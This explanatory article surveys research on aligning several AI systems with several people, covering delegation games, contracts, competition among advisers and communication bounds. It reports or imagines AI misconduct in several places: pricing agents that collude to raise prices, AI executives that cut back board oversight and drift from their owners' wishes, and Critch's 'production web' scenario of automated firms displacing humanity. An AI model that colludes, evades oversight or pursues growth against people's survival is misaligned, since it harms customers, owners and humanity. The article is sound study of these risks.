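# Aligning several AI systems with several people

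## What changes when alignment involves several AIs and several people?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people want them to. The term also refers to how far an AI system acts as a specified person or group wants, or as a written standard requires. Most alignment methods assume one AI system and one party to satisfy, usually the user or the company that built the system. This assumption works for a chatbot that answers one person's question, but it works less well when a family's AI assistant negotiates the price of a holiday with an airline's AI while the parents and children still disagree about where to go.

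Research on aligning several AIs with several people draws on machine learning, economics and game theory, which is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Terms

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts, and an agent is an AI system that chooses actions. The terms come from economics. Suppose a homeowner (the principal) hires a builder (the agent) but cannot watch all the work. Economists take the builder's goals as given and ask what contract would give the builder reason to work well. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that AI developers face a more basic question, because they have to choose the agent's goals. Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, which is often true of a walking robot but rarely of a rock. Speaking of an AI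 system's goals therefore need not imply that it has a mind.

An agent picks its actions by a policy, a rule that takes in what the agent observes and puts out the next action. A policy can be as simple as a thermostat's, but in modern AI systems it is usually a trained neural network. Much of the training relies on a reward, a number that scores how well the agent did. Reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy to collect more reward. In chess the result of the game can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so chatbot developers turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developers train a second network to predict those judgements, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second network scores highly. In its usual form, RLHF gives each answer a single score even when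 the people comparing answers disagreed, so the method already involves an implicit choice among people's wishes.

Three more terms come from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, when everyone drives on the left, no driver does better by moving to the right. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, as when two nurses swap shifts and both prefer the new rota. A social dilemma is a situation in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would. At a football match, each spectator sees better by standing, whatever the others do, but once everyone stands, nobody's view has improved and everyone's legs ache. Sitting down together would be a Pareto improvement, but it would not last, because any spectator could then get a better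 view by standing.

### One or many people, one or many AI systems

The usual way to divide up the subject comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a report on how AI research might lower the risk of human extinction. The report sorts situations by the number of people and the number of AI systems, always listing the number of people first.

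| Case | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One person's assistant books her a dentist | The starting point: getting one system to do what one person wants |
| Single/multi | A warehouse owner runs forty robots | The systems must coordinate and divide the work |
| Multi/single | A town council uses one system to draft its budget | Somebody must choose among the councillors' wishes |
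| Multi/multi | Shoppers, shops and couriers each use agents of their own | Both of these, plus strategic dealings among agents with different principals |

It is not always clear what counts as one person. Critch and Krueger count a company or a ministry as one if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one, but they leave open when that holds. A forum post, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), argues that humans are not aligned with each other at any level above the individual, so an AI system can hardly align with humans in general. On that view, even the single/single case relies on a convenient but false assumption when the one "person" is a corporation.

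Critch and Krueger count AI systems as separate when their algorithms run on separate physical or virtual units, with a lot of information moving within each unit and comparatively little between them. By that test, a thousand copies of one model, each working on its own task, are a thousand systems. Critch and Krueger resist calling the whole fleet a single agent because that hides the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the units and balancing each unit's freedom against how well the group functions.

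With a second person, an AI system may have to choose between conflicting preferences. If one councillor wants a library and another wants a car park, making the system more capable will not settle which it should fund. Somebody has to pick an aggregation rule, a method that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or reward.

Adding a second AI system creates a problem of interaction, even when all the systems serve one owner. The standard mathematical model for this case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which all the agents share one reward but each sees and acts on only part of the situation. Two warehouse robots with the same goal can still block each other in an aisle. Critch and Krueger worry about larger versions of this failure, such as fleets that waste energy or pollute because nobody designed their joint behaviour. They also worry that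 AI systems could coordinate better than anyone expected, for instance by jointly bargaining with states or powerful corporations.

When the agents also have different principals, each agent's best move depends on what agents with other goals will do, and the agents can face the same social dilemma as the football crowd. Game theorists call this a delegation game, in which an agent plays for each principal but may not share that principal's preferences.

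Critch and Krueger divide successful delegation into three human abilities, which they illustrate with a chief executive, Alice, who hands work to an employee, Bob. Comprehension is Alice's grasp of how Bob works and what he will do. Instruction is her ability to convey what she wants. Control is her ability to keep or regain command of the situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for example by cancelling Bob's building pass. Critch and Krueger treat control separately, even though pulling a plug could be seen as another instruction, because control can override everything that came through the other channels.

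All three abilities get harder to define as more people are involved. Critch raised this difficulty in the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He asked whether a group understands a system if each member does, or whether the members must also be able to hold a productive meeting about it. He said group control means that a team can collectively take back what it delegated. Five owners who share a system must also decide how many of them have to agree to switch it off, a choice Alice doesn't face on her own. If any one of them can switch it off, each can overrule the other four, but if all five must agree, one person can keep it running by refusing.

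Critch and Krueger argue against solving the single/single case, with one person and one AI system, and leaving the rest for later. Their multiplicity thesis holds that soon after somebody learns to delegate well to one powerful AI system, there will probably be many such systems and many people seeking to control them. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may disagree about how to use a system they had not been sure would work. The creators will also have reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories will have reason to build their own. A breakthrough in single/single delegation could therefore do harm outside the laboratory, because its designers will not have allowed for the other people and systems it meets.

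How much this matters depends on whether ordinary politics can cope, and the report's evidence on that consists of analogies. Critch and Krueger's hopeful example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which came 14 years after the scientific discovery behind it. Their worrying example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from the trading algorithms of competing firms. These analogies don't settle the question, partly because 14 years is quick for a treaty but very slow for software. Critch and Krueger make no forecast and argue only that it is wise to work out the technical problems of the multi/multi case before the world needs the answers.

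### The operator's wishes and everyone else's

The four cases leave out people who are not principals but are still affected. Korinek and Balwit account for these people by distinguishing direct from social alignment. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, including the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference between the two lies in what economists call externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated.

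Direct alignment can fail at three points. The operator may misjudge what she wants, she may fail to convey it, or the system may carry it out badly. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Tim tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother, but wakes his boss because his brother is in the contact list as Jonathan. Social alignment can fail even when all three steps succeed. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system that successfully maximises the time people spend on a social network but also increases political polarisation. When he finds out, he does not change course. In a companion example, the system has the same effect but Mark is dismayed, and Korinek and Balwit count this as a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal. Telling the two failures apart therefore requires knowing what the operator wanted, since the system can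 behave the same way in both.

To illustrate the conflict, suppose a shop buys heaters at £20 each, and its owner tells a pricing assistant to earn as much as it can. Five customers would pay up to £50 for a heater, and five others would pay up to £30.

| Price | Shop's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £28 for everyone | £80 | £120 | £200 |
| £48 for everyone | £140 | £10 | £150 |
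| £48 or £28, according to the customer | £180 | £20 | £200 |

(A customer's gain is the most she would have paid, minus the price.) If the assistant must post one price, it will choose £48. The owner gets what he asked for, but five people go without a heater, and the customers lose more than the shop gains. The assistant is directly aligned but, by almost any standard, not socially aligned. In the last row, an assistant that can guess what each customer would pay earns £180. The total gain is £200, the same as when everyone pays £28, so anyone who judges society's welfare by adding up the gains will see no loss. Yet the customers are £100 worse off than at £28. As Korinek and Balwit note, a plain sum measures efficiency and ignores who gets what. Any claim that a system is socially aligned therefore needs a stated standard.

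Korinek and Balwit's own standard does not require a full ranking of outcomes, because people disagree and no aggregation rule resolves every disagreement. Society may agree that A is better than both B and C but have no settled view on B against C. Mathematicians call such an incomplete ranking a partial ordering. On this definition, a system is socially aligned if its choices never contradict the part of the ranking on which society broadly agrees. Larger groups agree on less, so the standard covers fewer choices. At the scale of humanity, Korinek and Balwit suggest, it might still include avoiding extinction and keeping a human in the loop for the gravest decisions of autonomous weapons.

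Under this definition, nothing the system does can count as social misalignment where a society is divided, and those are often the cases people most want settled. The definition also permits a good deal of harm. Two corporations with competing AI systems may hurt each other badly, but Korinek and Balwit still call the systems socially aligned at the national level as long as the competition is lawful and benefits consumers. Roughly the same applies to the heater shop, since most countries let a shop charge what it likes but forbid two shops to fix a price together.

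Korinek and Balwit also ask where society should apply its norms. So far, society has mostly imposed norms on operators and trusted them to pass those norms on to their machines. This works if the operator obeys the norms and the machine obeys the operator. If either doesn't, they argue, society has reason to impose norms on the AI system itself. They expect this to matter more as AI systems take over decisions that people used to make.

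### Three meanings of "social" or "multi-agent" alignment

Researchers use these phrases for at least three different properties, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. If a second heater shop opens across the road with its own pricing assistant, one of these properties can hold without the others.

Social alignment, as defined above, is a property of a single system. An evaluator can test one model at a time by putting it in a range of situations and checking, for example, whether it lies to customers or discriminates against some of them. Stable Alignment is a training method that aims at this property. It uses feedback from a simulated society of language models to train a single model.

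A separate body of work is about whether agents' goals are compatible with one another. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) calls this objective alignment and traces it to research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which aims to give agents enough incentive to work together on a task. An evaluator of objective alignment checks whether the agents cooperate and complete the task, but not whether the task is good for anyone else.

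A group of interacting agents is aligned when their joint behaviour meets the standard set for the group, which can be established only by examining the combined result. In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a survey of more than 200 publications, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish aligning one model from aligning many agents. They write that aligning one language model mostly means steering its outputs through human feedback and further training, while aligning many agents is an organisational problem of how the agents develop shared norms and ways to coordinate. In their example, traffic agents work together to keep a city moving but make it less fair in the process.

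The two pricing assistants could also both learn that neither gains from undercutting the other. Each would be polite and truthful and treat all customers alike, and their goals would be fully compatible. But customers would pay £48 because they had no cheaper option, and the pair would fail as a group by any standard that protects customers. Something close to this has happened in an experiment. Carichon and colleagues cite work by Fish and colleagues (2024) in which pricing agents built on language models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

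Conflict among agents can also produce a good result. If the assistants fight a price war, their goals are opposed, and the customers get cheap heaters. Opposing lawyers in a courtroom are a human example. So agreement among agents is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result, and a study that finds more cooperation has not shown that anyone outside the group is better off.

### Does "multi-multi alignment" mean anything?

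Critch told the Future of Life Institute's interviewer that "the multi-multi alignment concept", meaning alignment between several AIs and several people, "almost doesn't make sense". For one person and one machine, he sees a usable definition, which he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, that the system intends to help its user. With many people, he cannot say what the machines should be aligned to, because no single function represents the values of people who disagree. If some people got rich very fast from a population of AI systems while others got poor, he says, the systems would be aligned for some of them, and a long debate would follow about which people the word "aligned" was meant to cover.

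He thinks the debate is important, and wants to keep it separate from the question of whether AI will lead to human extinction. Nearly everyone can agree that it should not, without first agreeing on what is good. This is partly why Critch and Krueger organised their report around delegation rather than alignment. They noted a further ambiguity in the older term, since calling a set of AI systems "aligned" could mean that each system is aligned with its own principal or that the set as a whole is aligned.

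He objects to a word, but he does not think the underlying problem is small. In the same interview, he said the multi-multi case was the most neglected source of danger because responsibility in it is so spread out. He compared it to a patient getting a large medical bill after the doctor's office, the call centre and the insurer have each done roughly their own job. None of them wanted that result, and none is clearly at fault. He expects companies to fix the failures that customers can blame on them and leave those that arise between companies.

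Carichon and colleagues instead keep the word "alignment" but use it to describe a continuing process, because agents in a shared setting adapt to one another and people's preferences shift as they deal with the agents. Most alignment research, they argue, treats alignment as something a developer does once and the system then retains. Alignment also depends on whether the setting is collaborative (one shared goal), mixed (a shared goal alongside private ones) or competitive. They want researchers to study the agents' objectives, basic human values and the preferences of particular users together.

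In an example from Carichon and colleagues, agents for a humanitarian charity, two governments and a logistics company have to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. The agents share the goal of delivering aid effectively, but the charity wants it to go by need, the governments would rather put their own citizens first, and the company wants to keep its costs down. The researchers warn that if the agents focus only on completing the task, they may do it in a way that violates human values, for example through bias in who gets help. The agents count as aligned only if they can complete the task together while safeguarding humanity's well-being and without upsetting "the balance and the plurality" of users' preferences and values.

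This definition is demanding, but it leaves open Critch's question of which balance to choose. Where no plan suits everyone, Carichon and colleagues recommend looking among the Pareto-optimal ones, where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This excludes wasteful plans but little else. If the two governments have 100 medical kits to divide and each wants as many as it can get, every division that uses all the kits is Pareto-optimal, including one that gives all 100 to one side. Carichon and colleagues recognize this gap and ask for well-defined metrics to choose among the trade-offs, but they do not supply any.

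The two positions are closer than they first appear. Critch's objection is strongest against alignment with "human values" at large, and much weaker against alignment with a written standard, such as a price ceiling or a rule that aid goes by need. He partly concedes this when he mentions basic human rights and needs as things many people agree on, and Korinek and Balwit reach roughly the same conclusion with their partial ordering. It makes sense to ask whether a group of agents meets such a standard, and the dispute is then about who gets to write it.

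Carichon and colleagues add a reason to keep checking a group after it starts work. A group that meets its standard at first may drift from it as members defer to a dominant agent, or as responsibility is spread among them. The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from studies of people, including bystanders in emergencies, manipulative employees and children in discussion groups. Experiments are needed to show whether AI agents go wrong in the same ways, and Carichon and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no existing simulation environment had been designed to test this.

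## If each AI serves its own person well, does the group do well?

The group can do badly even if each AI serves its own person well, and a game with two people and two AIs shows why. Maya and Owen farm neighbouring plots and water them from the same well. Each has an AI that sets the pump once, at the start of the season. An AI cooperates if it pumps the ration the farmers agreed on, and defects if it pumps as much as it can. The table gives each farmer's profit for the season in thousands of pounds, with Maya's first.

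| | Owen's AI cooperates | Owen's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's AI cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Maya's AI defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both AIs are perfectly loyal, so each pursues only its own farmer's profit. If Owen's AI cooperates, Maya's AI can earn her 4 by defecting but only 3 by cooperating. If Owen's AI defects, Maya's AI earns her 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better for Maya either way, so her AI defects. Owen's AI has the same payoffs, so it defects too. The well runs low in July and each farmer makes 1, although they could have made 3 each by cooperating. Neither AI disobeyed or miscalculated, so making them cleverer or more obedient would not help. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma.

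Making the AIs good at cooperating with each other may not fix this. Suppose the company that makes the pumps wants to see how they cope with a dry well, so it trains both AIs on a reward that gives each of them 5 if both pumps run flat out and 0 otherwise. The AIs now have identical goals and coordinate perfectly, but they both defect to get 5 each, and the farmers again make 1 each.

### Measuring loyalty and cooperation

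*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models both failures mathematically. It treats a delegation game as two games played with the same moves, one scored by the agents' payoffs and the other by the principals'. The paper calls an agent's failure to act on its principal's preferences a problem of control, using the word more broadly than Critch and Krueger do. It calls the agents' failure to work well together a problem of cooperation. Each problem is split into alignment (whether the preferences match) and capability (how well the agents satisfy the preferences they have), which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

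Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's over every possible outcome, including unlikely ones. Doubling all of Maya's payoffs or adding ten to each would leave her preferences unchanged, so Sourbut and colleagues put both sets of payoffs into a standard form before measuring the distance between them. In their experiments, they subtract the average from each payoff and then divide the resulting list by its length as a vector. Maya's payoffs across the four outcomes are 3, 0, 4 and 1, and subtracting their average of 2 leaves 1, −2, 2 and −1. The pump company's AI has payoffs of 0, 0, 0 and 5, which become −1.25, −1.25, −1.25 and 3.75. After each list is divided by its length, the distance between them gives an individual alignment of 0.17. Identical preferences would give 1, and exactly opposite preferences would give 0.

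Individual capability is the share of the available gain that an agent secures for itself, given what the others do. An agent that always finds its best reply scores 1, whatever its goals are.

For collective alignment, Sourbut and colleagues imagine an agent whose only goal is the welfare of all the agents together, and measure how far each real agent's preferences are from that agent's. Agents with stronger preferences count for more. Collective capability measures how far the agents get above the worst equilibrium, towards the highest average payoff they could reach together. The measure is the same whether they do this through promises, communication or norms.

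| | Loyal AIs | The pump company's AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | 1 | 0.17 |
| Individual capability | 1 | 1 |
| Collective alignment | 0.11 | 1 |
| Collective capability | 0 | 1 |
| Each farmer's profit | 1 | 1 |

A developer who tested only whether each AI served its own farmer would pass the loyal pair, and a developer who tested only teamwork would pass the pump company's pair. A good score on one measure is no evidence about the others, because Sourbut and colleagues prove that any three of the four measures can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value.

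The damage can be much worse than in the farmers' game. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game in which two perfectly loyal and capable agents have two moves each. At its only equilibrium, the principals lose almost the whole gap between the best and worst conceivable results. In another family of games, the loss at the only equilibrium approaches the maximum even as the agents' preferences approach full agreement. Slight errors can also bring the group close to the worst result in games where every agent would get its ideal result if all played perfectly.

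Their main theorem puts a ceiling on what the principals can lose. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

Loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [E + (1 − CC) × G] + R

Here the loss is the principals' best possible average payoff minus the one they got. The first term adds up each agent's misalignment with its principal. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of pair i, mᵢ is the strength of that principal's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K depends on how one measures distance. The part in square brackets covers the agents' own failures. E is the largest reduction in payoff that their individual errors can cause, CC is their collective capability, and G is the gap between their best average payoff and their worst equilibrium. The factor r converts the agents' units of payoff into the principals'. R is a remainder that is zero if the conversion rate is the same for every pair, or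 if the agents' preferences are identical.

With the loyal AIs, every term is zero except r × (1 − CC) × G, so the ceiling is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, and the farmers do lose exactly 2 each. With the pump company's AIs, the ceiling is about 9, although the farmers can't lose more than 2 each on average in any outcome of this game. The theorem is therefore much more informative when the agents are close to loyal.

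The remainder R reflects a result that Sourbut and colleagues describe as counterintuitive. Even perfect loyalty, capability and cooperation together do not guarantee the principals the highest average payoff. Suppose Maya's AI records her profit in hundreds of pounds and Owen's AI records his in thousands. Each AI still ranks the outcomes exactly as its farmer does. But if the two AIs cooperate by maximising the sum of their recorded scores, rationing scores 30 + 3, while letting Maya pump flat out as Owen holds back scores 40 + 0. They choose the second option, and Owen makes nothing. The result is Pareto-optimal, since Owen can't earn more unless Maya earns less, but the farmers average £2,000 instead of £3,000. Cooperation among agents always gives each principal some weight, and somebody has to check whether the weights are fair.

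To test the theory, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes, varying one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, perhaps because coordinating is easy in a small game. They also tried to estimate the measures from limited observations, as anyone studying real systems would have to. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because judging capability means comparing what the agents achieved with outcomes they may never have produced.

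In the model, each principal has exactly one agent and only the agents act, so it doesn't cover a family that shares an assistant or a farmer who turns down the pump by hand.

### Binding contracts

The farmers could use an older remedy, a contract. Suppose their AIs can agree, before setting the pumps, that any AI that defects pays 2 to the other party. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Owen's AI cooperates | Owen's AI defects |
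|---|---|---|
| Maya's AI cooperates | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Maya's AI defects | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If Owen's AI cooperates, Maya's AI now earns 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If Owen's AI defects, Maya's AI earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So cooperating is better either way, and any payment above 1 would have the same effect. Each AI still serves only its own farmer, but both have good reason to sign, since signing brings each farmer 3 and refusing leaves each with 1.

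The contract does nothing about disloyalty. The pump company's AIs can still get 5 each by both defecting, because the payments cancel.

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) extends this idea from a single choice to agents that act over many steps and learn by trial and error. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. The contract is a rule for moving reward between agents, depending on the situation and what the agents do, and it may include a payment on signing. The transfers always sum to zero. The contract changes the agents' rewards but doesn't restrict their actions.

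That freedom distinguishes the scheme from two earlier ones. Some researchers let agents give each other rewards as gifts, but gifts cannot change a game's Nash equilibria, because an agent gains nothing by promising a gift it can later withhold. Others let agents bind themselves to particular actions, but an agent will do so only if the deal leaves it better off in the original game, which excludes many useful deals. In a game called Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, and the apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns no reward, so no agent would commit to it without getting something in return. An agent would clean for a share of the apples' value, which the others would gladly give.

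Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts yields the highest total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's plan remains its best choice at every point the game could reach, so no agent can gain from threats it would not carry out. The proof assumes that the agents can see the full state of the game and write a rich enough range of contracts, and that only one agent proposes them. It also assumes that it is possible to tell who deviated under the contract, either from a record of everyone's actions or from the situation that follows.

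The researchers then trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games. With a standard learning algorithm, contracts brought total reward close to the best possible in the simpler games but fell short in some larger ones, apparently because the agents settled on contracts before learning how to act under them. A training method called MOCA separates the two steps. It first imposes randomly chosen contracts so that the agents learn to act under each, then fixes that behaviour and trains them to propose and accept contracts. In the three more complex games, agents trained with MOCA matched or beat a single controller trained to run all of them, except in a two-agent harvesting game with so much space that the agents hardly got in each other's way. But the designers had to write the form of the contracts by hand for each game, so the agents chose only the size of a payment and did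 not have to work out what a useful contract would be about.

The larger assumption is that contracts will be enforced. In these experiments, signing a contract directly changes the agents' rewards, so, as Christoffersen and colleagues note, there is "no concept of 'breaking' a contract". Maya and Owen would need a meter on each pump that neither could tamper with, and a bank or court that could collect the payment from an unwilling farmer. The theorem shows what selfish agents would gain from such institutions, but not how to build them.

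The gains may also go to one side. Suppose Maya's AI makes the only proposal. It can add a clause under which Owen pays 2 on signing. Owen then ends with 1, the same as without a contract, and Maya takes 5. The outcome is still optimal by the theorem's standard because the total is 6. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the guarantee fails with two or more possible proposers, so it would not hold if Owen's AI could also make proposals, even though that would seem fairer. They suggest that designers who want fairness limit how much reward a contract can transfer, which may reduce the total.

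The contract does not protect people outside it. The two heater shops, for example, could use the same kind of contract to keep their prices at £48, by agreeing that whichever undercuts the other must pay a penalty.

### Competition as a substitute for loyalty

Conflict between AIs can benefit a person. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask when one user can do well with several AIs, none of which is aligned with her. The AIs' providers want to influence her decisions.

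Suppose Maya needs a new pump, and only one of two brands, Red or Blue, suits her soil. She doesn't know which, but both manufacturers' AIs do. The right pump is worth 1 to her and the wrong one is worth 0. Each AI's payoff is her benefit, plus 3 if she buys its company's pump. The table shows the payoffs when Red is the right choice.

| Maya's choice | Maya | Red's AI | Blue's AI | Average of the two AIs |
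|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red pump | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Blue pump | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Neither AI is a trustworthy adviser, but their biases are opposite. When the two payoffs are averaged, the sales bonus adds 1.5 whichever pump Maya buys, and subtracting that 1.5 leaves exactly her own payoff. The same holds when Blue is the right choice. The convex hull of a set of functions is the set of all their weighted averages. Collina and colleagues' central condition is that the user's payoffs lie in the convex hull of the AIs' payoffs, at least approximately and after adding or subtracting a constant.

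If the AIs' answers sometimes led Maya to buy a Red pump when she needed a Blue one, Blue's AI could gain by giving her the evidence. More generally, suppose any single provider could lead Maya to her best choice by switching to full honesty. In a Nash equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each already does at least as well as it would if she made her best choice. The same is true of any weighted average of their payoffs. Maya's own payoff is such an average minus a constant, so the same is true of her.

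Collina and colleagues prove three results of this kind, each with its own assumptions:

- If a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to her best action, she does equally well in every equilibrium among the misaligned ones. She must talk to all of them and respond to them optimally.
- A less strategic user, who honestly reports her current estimates and usually but not always picks the action that looks best, does nearly as well. Here an aligned AI would have to be able to teach her roughly what each action is worth.
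- If the user instead tests all the AIs and then deals only with the one that serves her best, she does nearly as well as with an aligned AI, without any extra assumption about how information is distributed.

All three results depend on the convex-hull condition, which is easy to violate. If Maya could also keep her old pump, both companies would want to talk her out of it, and no average of their payoffs would remove that shared bias. Adding companies makes the condition easier to meet only if they differ in the right ways. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. The sponsors' biases cancel if all the relevant companies take part, but presumably not if they all profit when the doctor prescribes some drug instead of none.

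The model also assumes that each provider commits to a way of conversing and that the user knows what each has committed to. The commitment is much like a company fixing a model's weights at release. A Nash equilibrium does not rule out gains from several providers changing their strategies together, so Red and Blue could still do better by colluding against Maya.

The experiments support the condition in an artificial setting. Collina and colleagues used a language model with a written prompt to stand in for a person judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, then had a model rephrase the prompt 100 times to produce 100 imperfect imitators. The best weighted average of the imitators came substantially closer to the original than any single imitator. The same happened with film ratings, where the target was real people's average scores. However, rewording a prompt tends to produce errors in many directions,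 whereas commercial pressures may push every provider in the same direction. In separate simulations of the market in which the user picks one AI, her payoff was always at least as high as the theory predicted.

Even where competition gives Maya perfect advice, she still faces the dilemma at the well. Owen can get perfect advice too, and each adviser will correctly tell its own person that they do better by defecting.

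### The cost of agreeing

The farmers' AIs both knew the table of profits, which made their problem easier. Real agents may disagree about how much water is left or what a plan would achieve, and they need to communicate to settle such questions. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this takes.

In Nayebi's framework, N agents, some human and some AI, have M tasks. Each task has an objective that gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, then exchange messages and update those beliefs until their estimates of the expected score differ by at most a small margin ε, except with a small probability δ. Earlier work often assumed that the parties start from common prior beliefs, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had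 the same information. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had shown that two such agents can agree after a number of messages that does not depend on the number of possible states. Nayebi drops the assumption of common priors, noting that even two humans are unlikely to satisfy it.

Without common priors, the number of states starts to matter. If D is the number of states in the largest task, Nayebi proves that rational agents can reach agreement after a number of messages that grows no faster than:

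MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

Going from two agents to four multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 128. Going from one task to ten multiplies them by 10 and 1,000, respectively. The seventh power arises partly because every pair of agents has to agree, and each pair's allowed chance of failure shrinks as the group grows. D may be the most troublesome quantity, because the number of states grows very quickly as a task becomes more detailed. If thirty yes-or-no facts describe the farm, there are about a billion possible states.

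A formula like this gives a number of messages that is enough, but a cleverer method might need fewer. Nayebi therefore proves a lower bound as well, and concludes that no method can avoid a large number of messages when the number of tasks or agents is itself exponentially large. These results apply to agents with unlimited computing power and clear messages. With limited computing power and noisy messages, agreement is still possible, but the resources required grow exponentially in the number of states, agents and tasks. Nayebi treats his framework as a best case, so he thinks anything inefficient in it should be avoided in practice. He suggests looking for tasks with structure that keeps the number of states down, or for ways to coordinate that scale better.

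Nayebi calls this alignment, but his agents only have to agree about expected scores. Maya's and Owen's AIs could agree exactly on what each choice would bring and still both defect. Nayebi's bounds measure a difficulty of working together that adds to the problem of incentives.

### Are contracts, firms and votes enough?

People already have ways to escape dilemmas like the farmers', and in online discussions some alignment researchers take these as the starting point for how several AIs should serve several people. Maya's and Owen's AIs could sign a contract, or the village could put one AI in charge of the well and have an elected committee oversee it. The two methods can also be nested, as when a firm with AI shareholders deploys an AI that signs contracts with other firms' AIs. Because AI labour is cheap, some arrangements that are too laborious today might become practical, such as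 negotiating thousands of small contracts or letting citizens vote on many more decisions. On this view, researchers should look for where the existing methods fall short, and AIs will eventually do much of the work of improving them.

Critch (2021) doubts that existing institutions would survive the competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several versions of a story about a "production web". In the story, technology companies develop software that can do a manager's job. Firms that adopt it make decisions faster, and the others fall behind. The most automated firms increasingly trade with one another, in mining, construction and manufacturing, until together they can operate without anything from outside. They sell people cheap goods, so regulators who judge companies by consumer welfare find little to object to. By the time people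 conclude that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too much to stop them, and the firms gradually use up the farmland, water and air that humans need.

The story ends the same way in a version where firms automate engineering before management, and in another where banks and governments try to keep up. In the second, some banks automate themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the firms and their economies boom, while stricter countries either loosen their rules or fall behind. Critch calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it tends to reach the same result no matter which participants carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still gets there if one member wanders off for a while and a different person takes the lead. In the production web, the process is competitive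 pressure to produce, so if one company refuses to automate, a rival takes its place.

Critch therefore argues that working on the agents one at a time may not be enough. He recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against harming humanity, reducing competitive pressure, and designing more cooperative ways for firms to interact. In the farmers' example, the last two measures would change the payoffs without changing the AIs.

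Several critics replied that the AIs in the story looked misaligned in the ordinary, single-agent sense. They asked why an AI chief executive that really served its shareholders would not tell the board where the company was heading, and why a profitable company would stop delivering anything its owners valued. Critch answered that the board would ask for fewer check-ins, because a company that kept consulting its directors would lose to those that didn't. Every board might want all the companies to slow down, but the boards could still fail to agree on it, and he noted that antitrust law could prevent an agreement. A critic replied that a system that keeps its board satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a textbook case of misalignment.

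Part of this disagreement is over words. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and expects a succession of small, approved concessions to lower it, while his critics reserve the word for systems that would prevent this drift. They also disagree about how much a firm gains by neglecting people. The critics think the gain is small. For example, an owner might reinvest 95% of her income and spend the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvests 99%. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, she will still have about two-thirds of her original share of the economy after it has grown ten-thousand-fold. Critch accepted that supporting humans costs little in the long run, but he worried that in the early years, firms that pursue growth above all else might quickly push out the rest.

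They also disagreed about governments. One critic argued that a few powerful states control much of the world's economy and an even larger share of its AI and computing industries, and have regulated companies for far smaller reasons than the threat of extinction. If their AI advisers merely didn't lie to them, the leaders of these states would learn of the danger and could bargain to stop it, much as nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another. Another participant countered with a story in which military AIs honestly advise their governments to make hair-trigger threats, because both overrate the AIs' skill at bargaining. The critic doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over such decisions to AIs so bad at forecasting disaster.

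In that 2021 exchange, Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a single system taking over the world at no more than about 3%. These are personal judgements, and nobody in the exchange had measured how much speed a company gains by dropping its check-ins with the board. If the gain is slight, a contract like the farmers' may well be enough to make companies keep their check-ins, but a large gain would call for heavy penalties and an enforcer that companies could not outpace or escape by moving to another country.

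## What happens when well-behaved AI agents work in groups?

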